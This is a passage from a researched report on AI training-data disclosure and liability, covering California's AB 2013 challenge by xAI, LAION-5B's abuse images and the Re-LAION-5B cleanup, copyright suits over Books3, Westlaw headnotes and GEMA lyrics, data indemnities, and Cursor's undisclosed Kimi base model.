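The strength of xAI's trade secret argument depends on how much detail the law requires. A competitor could learn almost nothing from a page like OpenAI's. The argument is also hard to reconcile with xAI's claim that the law is vague, since a company that cannot tell how much it must disclose will struggle to show that disclosure would destroy its secrets. xAI could respond that the vagueness itself puts its secrets at risk, because the state might later demand more detail. xAI has published an EU summary for Grok 4.5, so the kinds of data it used for that model are no longer secret. However, California also requires details that the EU does not, such as when the developer first used its datasets.

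xAI's compelled speech claim does not depend on the summaries revealing secrets. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and xAI objects to having to publish the summary at all. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California told the appeal court the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency to the public. The bill's author, Jacqui Irwin, had said that consumers could use the information to "compare competing systems and services".

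Food labels have a similar purpose. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces these laws partly to academics who called for "nutrition facts for AI". A food label lets a shopper compare the sugar in two cereals, but a developer's description of its data as "trillions of tokens" would not help anyone choose between two chatbots. This weakens California's defence somewhat, although the developers chose the vague wording.

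In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. He did not rule that the law is constitutional, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates for free speech, supported the state in its July brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that large technology companies control what the public can find out about their systems and that transparency laws help users make informed decisions.

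xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse the refusal, and the court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* A broad ruling for xAI could reach well beyond training data. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that it could undo other transparency laws, including future ones.

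### Whether a list of contents is enough

Orr doubts that even a more detailed list would make developers accountable, because knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why a developer included it or how anyone could contest the choice. He gives the example of web crawlers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run their own, but outsiders do not know how these crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. A list of domains would show which sites a crawler favoured but not the rule it used to choose them.

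He also argues that developers build datasets by trial and error but document the process afterwards as an orderly series of steps, which hides the points where they could have chosen differently.

AB 2013 requires developers to explain how their datasets serve the system's purpose (its second category) and why they cleaned or changed the data (its ninth). OpenAI's answers to both would fit almost any language model. Stricter enforcement of the law might improve such answers, but it would still not produce the history of rejected alternatives that Orr wants.

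Supporters of disclosure reply that even a coarse summary gives regulators and litigants somewhere to start. In the Transformer article, Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a non-profit that filed a brief against xAI, calls transparency "the floor for AI governance, not the ceiling". The EU's first months of enforcement provide some evidence for this view. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted developers that had not published a summary. Regulators can easily notice a missing summary, and companies that keep ignoring formal requests risk a fine.

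Litigants can test the public statements in these summaries. For example, OpenAI states in its GPT-6 Astra summary that its crawler is designed to respect robots.txt. If a publisher found in its server logs that GPTBot had fetched pages its robots.txt disallowed, it would have evidence against that claim.

The reply works better for the EU than for California, where the statute sets up no procedure for questioning a vague answer. If B sold its model in the EU, it might disclose in its summary only that it had filtered web text for quality. The AI Office could then ask what the filter removed and why, and might learn about the missing package leaflets. C could read the same summary but would have no power to demand those details.

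## LAION-5B: abuse images found in a dataset behind image generators

California and the EU require summaries of training data, but neither law gives outsiders access to the data itself. Researchers could examine LAION-5B because LAION, a German non-profit that makes open datasets for AI research, published it in 2022. The dataset contained more than five billion image links and captions. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular family of models that generate images from written descriptions. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the misuse of technology, reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset, but people continued to use the Stable Diffusion models.

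### From web pages to apps

LAION distributed links and hosted no images. It took the address of each image in Common Crawl's archive of web pages and paired it with the alt text, a description that websites attach to pictures for people who cannot see them. Software discarded pairs whose text and image did not seem to match. David Thiel, the author of the Stanford study, told Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that each entry had a link, a caption, the image's dimensions and a few software estimates, such as how likely the image was to be explicit. Anyone who wanted to train a model on LAION-5B had to download the pictures from the original websites.

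| Stage | Who controlled it | What they held |
|---|---|---|
| Original websites | Social media platforms, adult sites and others | The images |
| Web archive | Common Crawl | Copies of pages, with the images' addresses |
| LAION-5B | LAION | Links, captions and software estimates |
| Training set | Stability AI and its partners | Images downloaded from the links |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Runway, then anyone with a copy | The model's parameters |
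| Fine-tuned versions | Hobbyists and hosting sites such as CivitAI | Altered parameters |
| Apps | App makers | A model, or a connection to one, and users' photographs |

Stability AI helped fund LAION-5B, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. It also supplied the computing power for Stable Diffusion, which researchers in Munich and at the company Runway had developed. Runway released version 1.5 in October 2022 as an open-weight model, so anyone could download its parameters. Thiel estimated a year later that hobbyists had made thousands of versions of it, mostly to make it better at producing explicit pictures.

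### How the Stanford study found the images

People who worked with LAION-5B had noticed suspicious captions before the study, but the law did not allow them to search for abuse images. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) and the research team never looked at the pictures and relied on hashes instead. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and child protection organisations keep lists of the hashes of known abuse images. The team submitted the most suspicious links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches a picture and compares its hash with such lists. To find images not yet on any list, the team used a program that estimates whether a picture shows abuse. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view such material, checked the results where it could.

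They found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. The other 2,218 were unconfirmed, which does not mean they were false alarms.

The true number was probably higher. About 30 per cent of the links the team checked no longer worked, so developers who downloaded the pictures in 2022 may have received abuse images that had disappeared by the time of the study. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the total could be two to five times what the team found.

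Some of the images came from mainstream social media and popular adult video sites, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Thiel suspected that many had escaped detection because platforms usually check a picture only when someone uploads it. Pictures uploaded before a platform began checking, or before their hashes were added to lists of known abuse images, can therefore stay online.

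LAION had tried to remove illegal content before releasing the dataset, using keywords and its own image-analysis software. Thiel thought some of the keywords made little sense, since people who post abuse images do not label them with legal terms. He told Hendrix that LAION could have removed every known image if it had worked with a child safety organisation while building the dataset. LAION knew its filters might have missed some images, and told a researcher who asked about illegal material in LAION-5B that "there's no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Massive AI dataset back online after being cleaned of child sexual abuse*.

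### The corrected dataset

LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023 and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. LAION (2024) complains that it heard about the study from Bloomberg only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. It says earlier notice would have let it act sooner.

In August 2024 LAION released a corrected version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. To make it, LAION compared the old dataset with hash lists from the Canadian centre, the Internet Watch Foundation (a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet) and Thiel, and removed 2,236 matching links. Thiel's list accounted for 1,714 of these, and the other 522 appeared only on the charities' lists, so the Stanford study had missed some known material.

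LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, because many of the links are probably dead, and says the figure refutes claims of many thousands. It is an upper bound only for files on the three lists, so it could omit abuse images that no organisation had yet recorded. LAION also compared exact fingerprints, which change completely if even one detail of a picture changes, so a resized copy of a known abuse image could have escaped the comparison.

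Publishing the corrected dataset was risky because Thiel had worried that people could find the abuse images by comparing it with the old one to see which links had been removed. To prevent this, LAION also removed about 65 million other entries that its software had flagged, which hid the illegal links among millions of harmless ones. People who still have the old dataset can delete everything missing from the new one without learning which links were illegal.

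### Why the models were harder to recall

LAION could not force anyone to clean an old copy, but it could at least tell them what to delete. Nobody can do the same for a trained model, whose parameters do not point back to individual pictures. Removing a link from the dataset changes nothing in a model that has already learned from the picture. A developer can train a replacement on clean data, but the old model still works on every computer that has it. (Copyright holders face the same difficulty when they want their works out of a model.)

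Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless the models had added safety measures. He called on legitimate platforms to stop offering such versions for download, particularly versions often used to make abuse images, as Fortune (2023) reported. Hugging Face replied that it regularly worked with regulators and child safety groups to remove abusive material, while CivitAI did not respond, according to PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos*. At the end of December 2023, Thiel knew of no platform that had removed a model because of the study.

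Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face in August 2024, the day before LAION announced the corrected dataset. The company described this as routine retirement of old research models. By then people had been copying and modifying the model for almost two years. That November, Partnership on AI (2024) published a case study by the child safety organisation Thorn. It still described models built on version 1.5 as the most popular way to generate abuse images in the dark web communities that trade them.

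A company that runs a model on its own servers can block certain requests, check each picture before the user sees it, or switch the model off. Thiel thought that closed models probably had similar problems in their training data, but outsiders could not check. His team could find the abuse images in LAION-5B because the dataset was open, but openly released models could not be recalled.

### Whether the abuse images caused harmful outputs

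Stable Diffusion could probably have produced abuse images even if its training data had contained none. Image generators can combine concepts they learned separately, so they can draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen one. The early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from ordinary pictures of children and sexual pictures of adults. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, Thiel writes that the abuse images do not necessarily influence the output "drastically" beyond the model's ability to combine these two concepts, but probably have some influence.

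The rarity of these images supports the rival explanation. The 1,008 validated items are about one in every 5.8 million entries. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were also trained mainly on the part of LAION-5B with English captions, which contained only 788 of the 1,714 links that LAION matched to Thiel's list. However, the dataset contained repeated copies of some abuse images, and a model is more likely to reproduce a picture that appears many times in its training data. Thiel was particularly concerned that repetition could reinforce the likenesses of specific victims, which is a separate danger from the general ability to produce such images.

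The direct test would be to retrain the model on a clean copy of the data and compare the two versions. But researchers would have to try to generate abuse images with both, which is generally a crime.

Stability AI filtered explicit pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022. A study by researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, MIT and elsewhere found that a later version produced a higher proportion of explicit content than version 2, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). This indirectly suggests that training data makes a difference, though the versions differed in other ways too. It does not show which pictures matter, because a filter for explicit content removes lawful adult images as well as abuse images.

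According to Thorn's case study, the models popular with offenders had been fine-tuned on adult sexual images, and some offenders had added abuse images of their own. The output of such a model could depend more on fine-tuning by its last user than on anything in LAION-5B.

On this evidence, the harmful outputs more likely come mainly from models combining lawful images, and removing 2,236 links would not have made the models safe. LAION released Re-LAION-5B in two versions, and the stricter one leaves out most explicit images of any kind, about 176 million entries in all. If combining lawful images is the main cause, this larger deletion does more to prevent harmful outputs than removing the links alone. Thiel likewise told Hendrix that deleting the known links was not enough, and suggested leaving out either explicit material or pictures of children. The abuse images still had to be removed,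 whatever their effect on the outputs, because every copy harms the child in it.

### The lawsuit against SpaceXAI and Stability AI

In March 2026, three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI (renamed SpaceXAI that July), the developer of Grok, in a federal court in California. *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed by the law firm Lieff Cabraser, alleges that a male perpetrator used a phone app to turn ordinary photographs of the girls into sexual images, which he then traded online. In July the plaintiffs amended the complaint to add Stability AI as a defendant. Two more plaintiffs joined, alleging that men related to them or their classmates had used Grok to make sexual images from their childhood photographs.

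The plaintiffs' March complaint alleged, partly on information from the police, that the app relied on Grok, but the July version alleges that it "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". Both could be true, since an app can use more than one model, but the change shows how hard it is to identify a base model from outside. The app's supply chain includes LAION-5B's links if it used an early version of Stable Diffusion, but the Stanford findings may be irrelevant to these images if it used Grok or a later Stability AI model.

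The app's maker is not a defendant. In March the plaintiffs alleged that xAI licensed Grok to "middleman" apps, many of them abroad, to profit from abusive images while avoiding liability. They argued that Grok runs only on xAI's servers, so xAI itself produced, possessed and distributed every image that such an app requested.

That argument does not fit an open-weight model, which an app maker can run on its own computers without Stability AI knowing. The claims against Stability AI therefore focus on what it did before release. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports that the plaintiffs allege the company knowingly released a model trained on abuse images and later weakened Stable Diffusion 2's safeguards because users disliked them.

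The allegation about what Stability AI knew may be difficult to prove, because the company released the first Stable Diffusion in August 2022, more than a year before the Stanford study. 404 Media reported that LAION's leaders had discussed in 2021 the possibility of abuse images in their datasets, but that does not show that Stability AI knew of it. In the allegation about safeguards, the plaintiffs argue that any model able to produce explicit images will foreseeably produce abuse images unless its developer prevents it. This argument does not depend on the contaminated data and is close to the rival explanation of the Stanford findings. Courts must still decide when the supplier of a component is liable for a finished product, an issue that also arose in litigation against Character.AI and Google.

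Stability AI told NPR that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong", and that it had "implemented robust safeguards". The statement did not address which model the app used. SpaceXAI did not respond to NPR, and neither company commented to CyberScoop.

The plaintiffs want damages and a court order requiring better safeguards. According to Lieff Cabraser, they propose two nationwide classes: people whose childhood photographs others altered with Grok, and people whose childhood photographs others altered with apps built on Stability AI's models. When the plaintiffs amended the complaint in July, the court had not ruled on whether any of the allegations were true.

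A separate class action over sexual images gives some idea of how SpaceXAI defends such claims. The company has asked the judge to move that case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings, KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports. It bases the request to move the case on terms of service that the plaintiffs dispute agreeing to.

Another proposed class action alleges that the company uses abusive images generated by Grok to train the chatbot further, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If that is true, checking pictures collected from the web would not keep all abuse images out of the training data, because some would come from the company's own product. Newly generated images would also be missing from the hash lists until someone found and recorded them.

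## Copyright disputes over data supplied by others: Books3, Ross Intelligence and GEMA

The plaintiffs in the Stability AI case will probably have to connect particular images to the company's models. Copyright owners can have a simpler claim, because copying a work without permission can be unlawful even if the model never reproduces it. They had filed 139 suits against AI companies in the United States by 31 August 2026, according to a map in *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), from the case-tracking blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. In some of these disputes, the developer had taken the works from a free dataset or paid a contractor for material derived from them.

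### How Books3 reached several companies

In 2020 the programmer Shawn Presser put the plain text of about 197,000 books online, taken from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. He named the collection Books3 after Books1 and Books2, the unreleased datasets OpenAI had used for GPT-3, and wanted independent developers to have something comparable. That December EleutherAI, then a volunteer research group, released The Pile, a free pretraining collection of 22 datasets. Books3 made up about 12 per cent of it.

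EleutherAI accurately named Bibliotik as the source of Books3 in its paper on The Pile, so any developer who looked up the dataset could have learned where the books came from. By contrast, many of the datasets in the Data Provenance Initiative's audit had wrong or missing licence labels.

Meta trained its LLaMA model on Books3 and reported this in a research paper in February 2023. The company Together then followed Meta's description to build RedPajama, a public copy of LLaMA's training data, and the start-up MosaicML used the books in RedPajama to train its MPT models. MosaicML has since admitted in court that it downloaded Books3 and the RedPajama books, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026). Databricks bought MosaicML in 2023 and is now its co-defendant.

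The developers had published or confirmed what data they used, so authors could find out without a leak. Later in 2023, *The Atlantic* put a searchable list of the books in Books3 online so that writers could look themselves up.

| Developer and model | How authors could tell | Status of the suit |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, LLaMA | Meta's research paper | Meta won on fair use in June 2025; other claims continue |
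| Bloomberg, BloombergGPT | Bloomberg's research paper | A judge let the suit go ahead in November 2025 |
| MosaicML and Databricks, MPT | MosaicML's published list of training data | Hearing on 18 December 2026; no trial date |
| Nvidia, NeMo Megatron | Nvidia's description of the model on Hugging Face | Most claims survived a ruling in May 2026 |
| Anthropic, Claude | Anthropic's confirmation that it had used The Pile | Settled for $1.5 billion; appeals filed against the approval |

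One of the remaining claims against Meta concerns torrenting, in which people who download a file commonly upload parts of it to others at the same time. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) lists the evidence-gathering on this point. In June 2026, thirteen of the authors asked the judge for permission to appeal against the fair use ruling (Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*). The December hearing could end the MosaicML case without a trial, since both sides have asked the judge to decide on the existing evidence. In the Nvidia case, the judge dismissed the claims of vicarious infringement, which would have made Nvidia answer for copying by others, but kept those about its own use of pirate libraries (Law360's *Nazemian et al v. NVIDIA Corporation*). Authors have also sued Microsoft over its Megatron model, in a complaint that the law firm Mishcon de Reya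 dates to 25 June 2025. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports a suit against Apple a few months later.

One group of authors, including Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, and several religious writers, did sue EleutherAI, which distributed Books3, alongside Meta, Microsoft and Bloomberg. The claims against Meta joined the main case in California, and the New York suit now names only Bloomberg. EleutherAI is no longer a defendant, perhaps partly because a non-profit that gives its dataset away has little money to pay damages.

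According to Knowing Machines' *Huckabee v. Meta*, the Huckabee plaintiffs also argued that the companies' models could not function without Books3 and were therefore themselves infringing adaptations of the books in it. In November 2023, the judge in the Meta case called a similar argument "nonsensical" because nobody could regard LLaMA itself as a version of any plaintiff's book. The claim that the models could not function without Books3 is also doubtful, since books supplied only about 4.5 per cent of LLaMA's training text and some of those came from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright works.

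### Why Thomson Reuters sued Ross as well as its contractor

Ross Intelligence was a start-up that let lawyers ask legal questions in plain English. Its search engine returned passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which are free of copyright. To train the search engine, Ross needed examples of questions matched with good and bad answers, so it paid a contractor, LegalEase Solutions, to write them.

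According to the appeal court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), LegalEase and a subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo had one legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, which the drafters labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. For thousands of the questions, the drafters relied on headnotes, the short statements of legal points that Thomson Reuters's editors write for its database, Westlaw.

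A drafter could turn the hypothetical headnote "A tenant may withhold rent if the landlord neglects essential repairs" into the question "May a tenant withhold rent if the landlord neglects essential repairs?" Westlaw links every headnote to the passage it is based on, and that passage was most often the one labelled "great". The editors' work therefore helped supply both the questions and the right answers.

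Thomson Reuters sued the contractor, LegalEase, in 2018 and Ross two years later. It had several reasons to sue Ross as well. Ross had commissioned the memos, converted them into a machine-readable form and trained on them. It was also taking Westlaw's customers. It ran advertisements comparing the two products, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters also argued that Ross had acted in bad faith by getting the content through LegalEase after being refused a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. If that is right, holding only the contractor responsible would let any developer get through a contractor what the owner had refused to license.

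The case still gives little guidance on when a developer is legally responsible for its supplier's acts. On appeal, Ross did not contest that the contractors' acts counted as its own, or that they had copied headnotes, so the judges did not have to decide either point. A developer that bought a finished dataset from an unrelated supplier, without ordering or directing the work, could argue that its position is different.

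The courts did have to decide whether the drafters copied the memo questions from the headnotes, which Thomson Reuters claimed to own, or from the judges' opinions, which nobody owns. In 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware said that the infringement dispute depended on the source. It compared the wording of 2,830 headnotes with the memo questions and the opinions. For 2,243 headnotes, it found the question so similar to the headnote and so different from the opinion that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

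LegalEase had also sent Ross 500 opinions with Westlaw's annotations attached. Ross said it did nothing with them, according to *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware. A delivery log would list these opinions next to the memos, so an investigator would need Ross's training records to tell which documents had reached the model.

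### What the Third Circuit decided and left open

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, ruled for Thomson Reuters. It held that the headnotes are original enough for copyright protection and that Ross's use of them was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves stressed that Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes "for a highly similar purpose". The decision was the first American appeal ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

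The court noted that Ross's system was not generative, since it found existing passages and wrote nothing new. A chatbot's developer can argue that training serves a different purpose when the product writes original text and does not replace the books it was trained on. But Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for a copyright owners' group, takes the court's reasoning as a warning to such developers. The developer of a chatbot that summarised case law for paying lawyers would have trouble distinguishing its product from Ross's on competition.

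Authors Alliance, a group of authors that favours wide access to knowledge, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect a form of words if there are only a few ways to express the idea. The objection has some force for headnotes, because their editors generally follow the court's own language and have to state the law accurately in about 800 characters.

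Ross has asked all the judges of the Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). Even if the ruling stands, it binds only the federal courts in that region, and the Books3 suits are in California and New York. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) concluded in November that American courts had not settled the matter.

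### Song lyrics inside ChatGPT

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known German songwriters, including Herbert Grönemeyer and Inga Humpe. When users asked ChatGPT for a song's lyrics with a simple prompt, it reproduced large parts of them word for word. Klos (2025) reported that nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics, so the main question at the hearing was whether the models had memorised them.

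Memorisation here means that a model's parameters contain a work in a form from which the model can reproduce it. The Munich Regional Court found on 11 November 2025 that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics. The court compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's replies and concluded that they were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

Unlike the reply about paracetamol, these outputs can be traced to a specific work, because three verses of a Grönemeyer song are very unlikely to match by coincidence. Comparing the outputs with the lyrics still cannot show which website OpenAI copied the words from or how many copies it had, but the court did not need to know this.

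European copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works in order to analyse them. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court accepted that this exception covers copies a developer makes while assembling training data, but not the memorising of whole lyrics during training. The court therefore held that both the memorised text in the model and the text in ChatGPT's replies were unlawful reproductions.

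OpenAI had argued that the user produces the reply and should be liable for it. The court disagreed, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and had designed, trained and run the models. Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* reports that a simple prompt did not make the user liable. A court might decide differently if a user worked hard to extract a protected text, for instance by pasting in half the song and asking for the rest.

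The ruling does not protect every company between the developer and the user. Härting, a German law firm, warns that rights holders can also seek court orders and damages against businesses that use AI systems. If company D's app displayed a song's lyrics, GEMA might take legal action against D even though D had never seen the training data.

The court rejected one of GEMA's claims, that ChatGPT violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

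A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London took a different view of what a model contains. In a case brought by Getty Images, it decided that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of the agency's photographs because the model did not store them. The two rulings rest on different laws and different evidence, but they are hard to reconcile on what a model retains from its training data. The legal blog TechnoLlama found parts of the Munich reasoning helpful and others unconvincing.

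OpenAI appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when the German music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that GEMA had also largely won against Suno, which makes an AI song generator. The same Munich court barred Suno from copying or training on works such as "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool" without permission, in a judgment that is also not final.

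### What the companies had to pay or destroy

The largest payment so far comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued the developer of Claude. In June 2025 a judge ruled that training on books was fair use but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. The parties then settled, and another judge approved the deal on 20 July 2026.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. It must also destroy the original files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and every copy made from them, unless it has a legal duty to keep them. The agreement does not require it to change its models. The Authors Guild reports that Anthropic told the court that neither library was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially.

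On that account, the settlement fits the wrong it was meant to remedy. Anthropic paid for how it acquired and kept the books, and deleting the files means it no longer keeps them. The same terms would not help a songwriter whose lyrics a model has memorised, because deleting training files does not change a model already trained on them. Cleaning LAION-5B did not change Stable Diffusion for the same reason.

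The Munich court went further and ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, and to disclose information. It also held OpenAI liable for damages, with the amount to be decided later. The judges acknowledged that a developer cannot easily remove training data from a finished model, but still held OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that OpenAI could filter replies, buy licences or retrain later models. A filter is the cheapest option, but it would only hide the lyrics from users. If the appeal court agrees that the memorised text is itself a copy, OpenAI will need a licence or a model that has not memorised the lyrics.

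Ross stopped operating in January 2021, before any court had found it liable and more than five years before the appeal ruling. It blamed the cost of the lawsuit. For a small company, the expense of defending a claim can matter more than any remedy a court might order.

Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals against the approval of the Anthropic settlement. Some authors left the settlement to sue separately, and Anthropic argues that a three-year time limit bars their claims (Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*). The case sets no binding precedent for other courts because it never reached a final ruling on appeal.

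### Whether documenting data invites lawsuits

Every developer in the table above had made some public statement about its data before authors sued, which supports the argument that litigation punishes companies for documenting what they use. Meta's behaviour also fits this argument. Authors sued over LLaMA in early July 2023, and the Llama 2 paper, released later that month, described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. However, the paper must have been nearly finished when they sued, and Meta also had competitors to consider.

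Secrecy offers a company little protection, because American courts can make it reveal its data. The best evidence for this is the Anthropic case. Anthropic's public confirmation that it had used The Pile led authors to sue. Discovery, the stage when each side has to hand over relevant documents, then revealed that the company had also downloaded more than seven million copies of books from the two pirate libraries. The $1.5 billion settlement covered those downloads, which Anthropic had not disclosed. The judge left Books3 out of the class of books covered, because its poor records made individual works too hard to identify.

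Discovery is available only after somebody has sued, and a judge will dismiss a complaint with too little support. It can also be very slow. Authors sued Nvidia in March 2024, and in April 2026 a judge was still ordering the company to produce basic information within a month, saying "it isn't that complicated". Databricks opposed a request for evidence about a newer model, DBRX, arguing that the authors' complaint did not cover it. Databricks had not named the datasets behind DBRX, as MosaicML had for MPT, so the authors had less information to support a claim about it.

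The existing lawsuits suggest that documenting training data makes a developer easier to sue and an early target, but not that it makes the developer more likely to lose. Meta published its use of Books3 and won on fair use. The lawsuits cannot show how much safer secrecy is, because nobody can count the developers who used Books3, never mentioned it and never faced a claim.

Disclosing datasets may even help a defendant. The three-year American time limit for copyright claims often starts when the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it. A company that named its datasets in 2021 could therefore argue that authors should have sued by 2024. This would be harder to argue for a company that hid its datasets.

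A legal duty to disclose could remove part of the disadvantage of disclosing, because it would apply to careful and secretive developers alike. But the summaries that California and the EU require need not name individual books, so developers who disclose more than the minimum still take a risk that their rivals avoid. GEMA's case shows that a model's output can also reveal what it was trained on, since OpenAI's product displayed the lyrics to anyone who asked for them.

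### How warranties and indemnities shift the cost

Companies that buy data can protect themselves by contract. In a warranty, the supplier promises that something is true, for example that it has the right to sell the data for AI training. In an indemnity, it promises to cover the buyer's losses if someone else sues the buyer. These terms only determine whether the buyer or the supplier ends up paying, because the copyright owner was not a party to the contract and can still sue the buyer.

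Suppose company A sells its forum posts and web pages to company B for $200,000, with a warranty that it has cleared the rights and an indemnity capped at the sale price. The collection turns out to contain 1,000 articles from a medical publisher, which sues B and settles for $3,000 per article, about the rate in the Anthropic case. B pays $3 million and recovers only $200,000 from A, or nothing if A has gone bankrupt.

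B would therefore do better to inspect A's records before buying than to rely on the promise. A warranty can discourage such checks if B's managers treat it as a reason not to ask where the articles came from. Indemnities also commonly exclude losses caused by the buyer's own instructions, so one might have been of limited use to a company in Ross's position, which had commissioned the disputed memos.

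Free datasets usually come with no protection against copyright claims. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences provide the work "as is", without warranties. A company that downloaded The Pile got Books3 for free and has no supplier to cover the cost of a claim over it.

Further down the chain, large providers have offered indemnities to attract business customers. Microsoft promised in September 2023 to defend customers sued over the output of its Copilot products, and OpenAI made a similar promise two months later for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API. Microsoft's promise applies only if the customer has used the product's built-in filters, and it doesn't cover customers who deliberately try to copy a protected work.

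B's indemnity to company C might cover the base model's output but exclude anything that resulted from C's fine-tuning. If a customer of D's app received a passage from a copyrighted drug guide, C would have to show that the passage came from B's pretraining data and not from C's own pharmacist conversations before B would pay. Even full reimbursement would not let D keep offering the app if a German court ordered it to stop.

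## Cursor's Composer 2: a product built on an undisclosed base model

A business that wants to check the licence or indemnity behind an AI product first needs to know which model it uses. Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool of the same name, released its Composer 2 model on 19 March 2026 without telling customers that the model was built on Kimi K2.5. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' parameters for anyone to download, made Kimi K2.5. A user discovered the connection within hours.

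### How the base model became public

Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, attributes the model's better scores to the company's "first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means giving an existing model more training of the same general kind, so a specialist could tell that Composer 2 was built on an earlier model. But Cursor had already released Composer 1 and Composer 1.5, and nothing in the post suggested that the earlier model belonged to someone else.

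A developer known as Fynn set up a proxy, a program that relays traffic between an application and its servers, and read the requests that Cursor's software was sending. According to VentureBeat, one of them contained this model identifier:

`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

Anysphere makes Cursor. "k2p5" stands for K2.5, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to favor whatever scored well. "0317" may be March 17, two days before the launch.

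An identifier is only a label an engineer typed, so it could have been wrong or out of date. It was also visible only by accident. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for Composer 1.5, and quickly blocked it for Composer 2 after Fynn's post.

The company confirmed the finding the same day. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). On 20 March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 had provided the foundation. It added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for others, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (full statement on programmer Simon Willison's blog, 2026).

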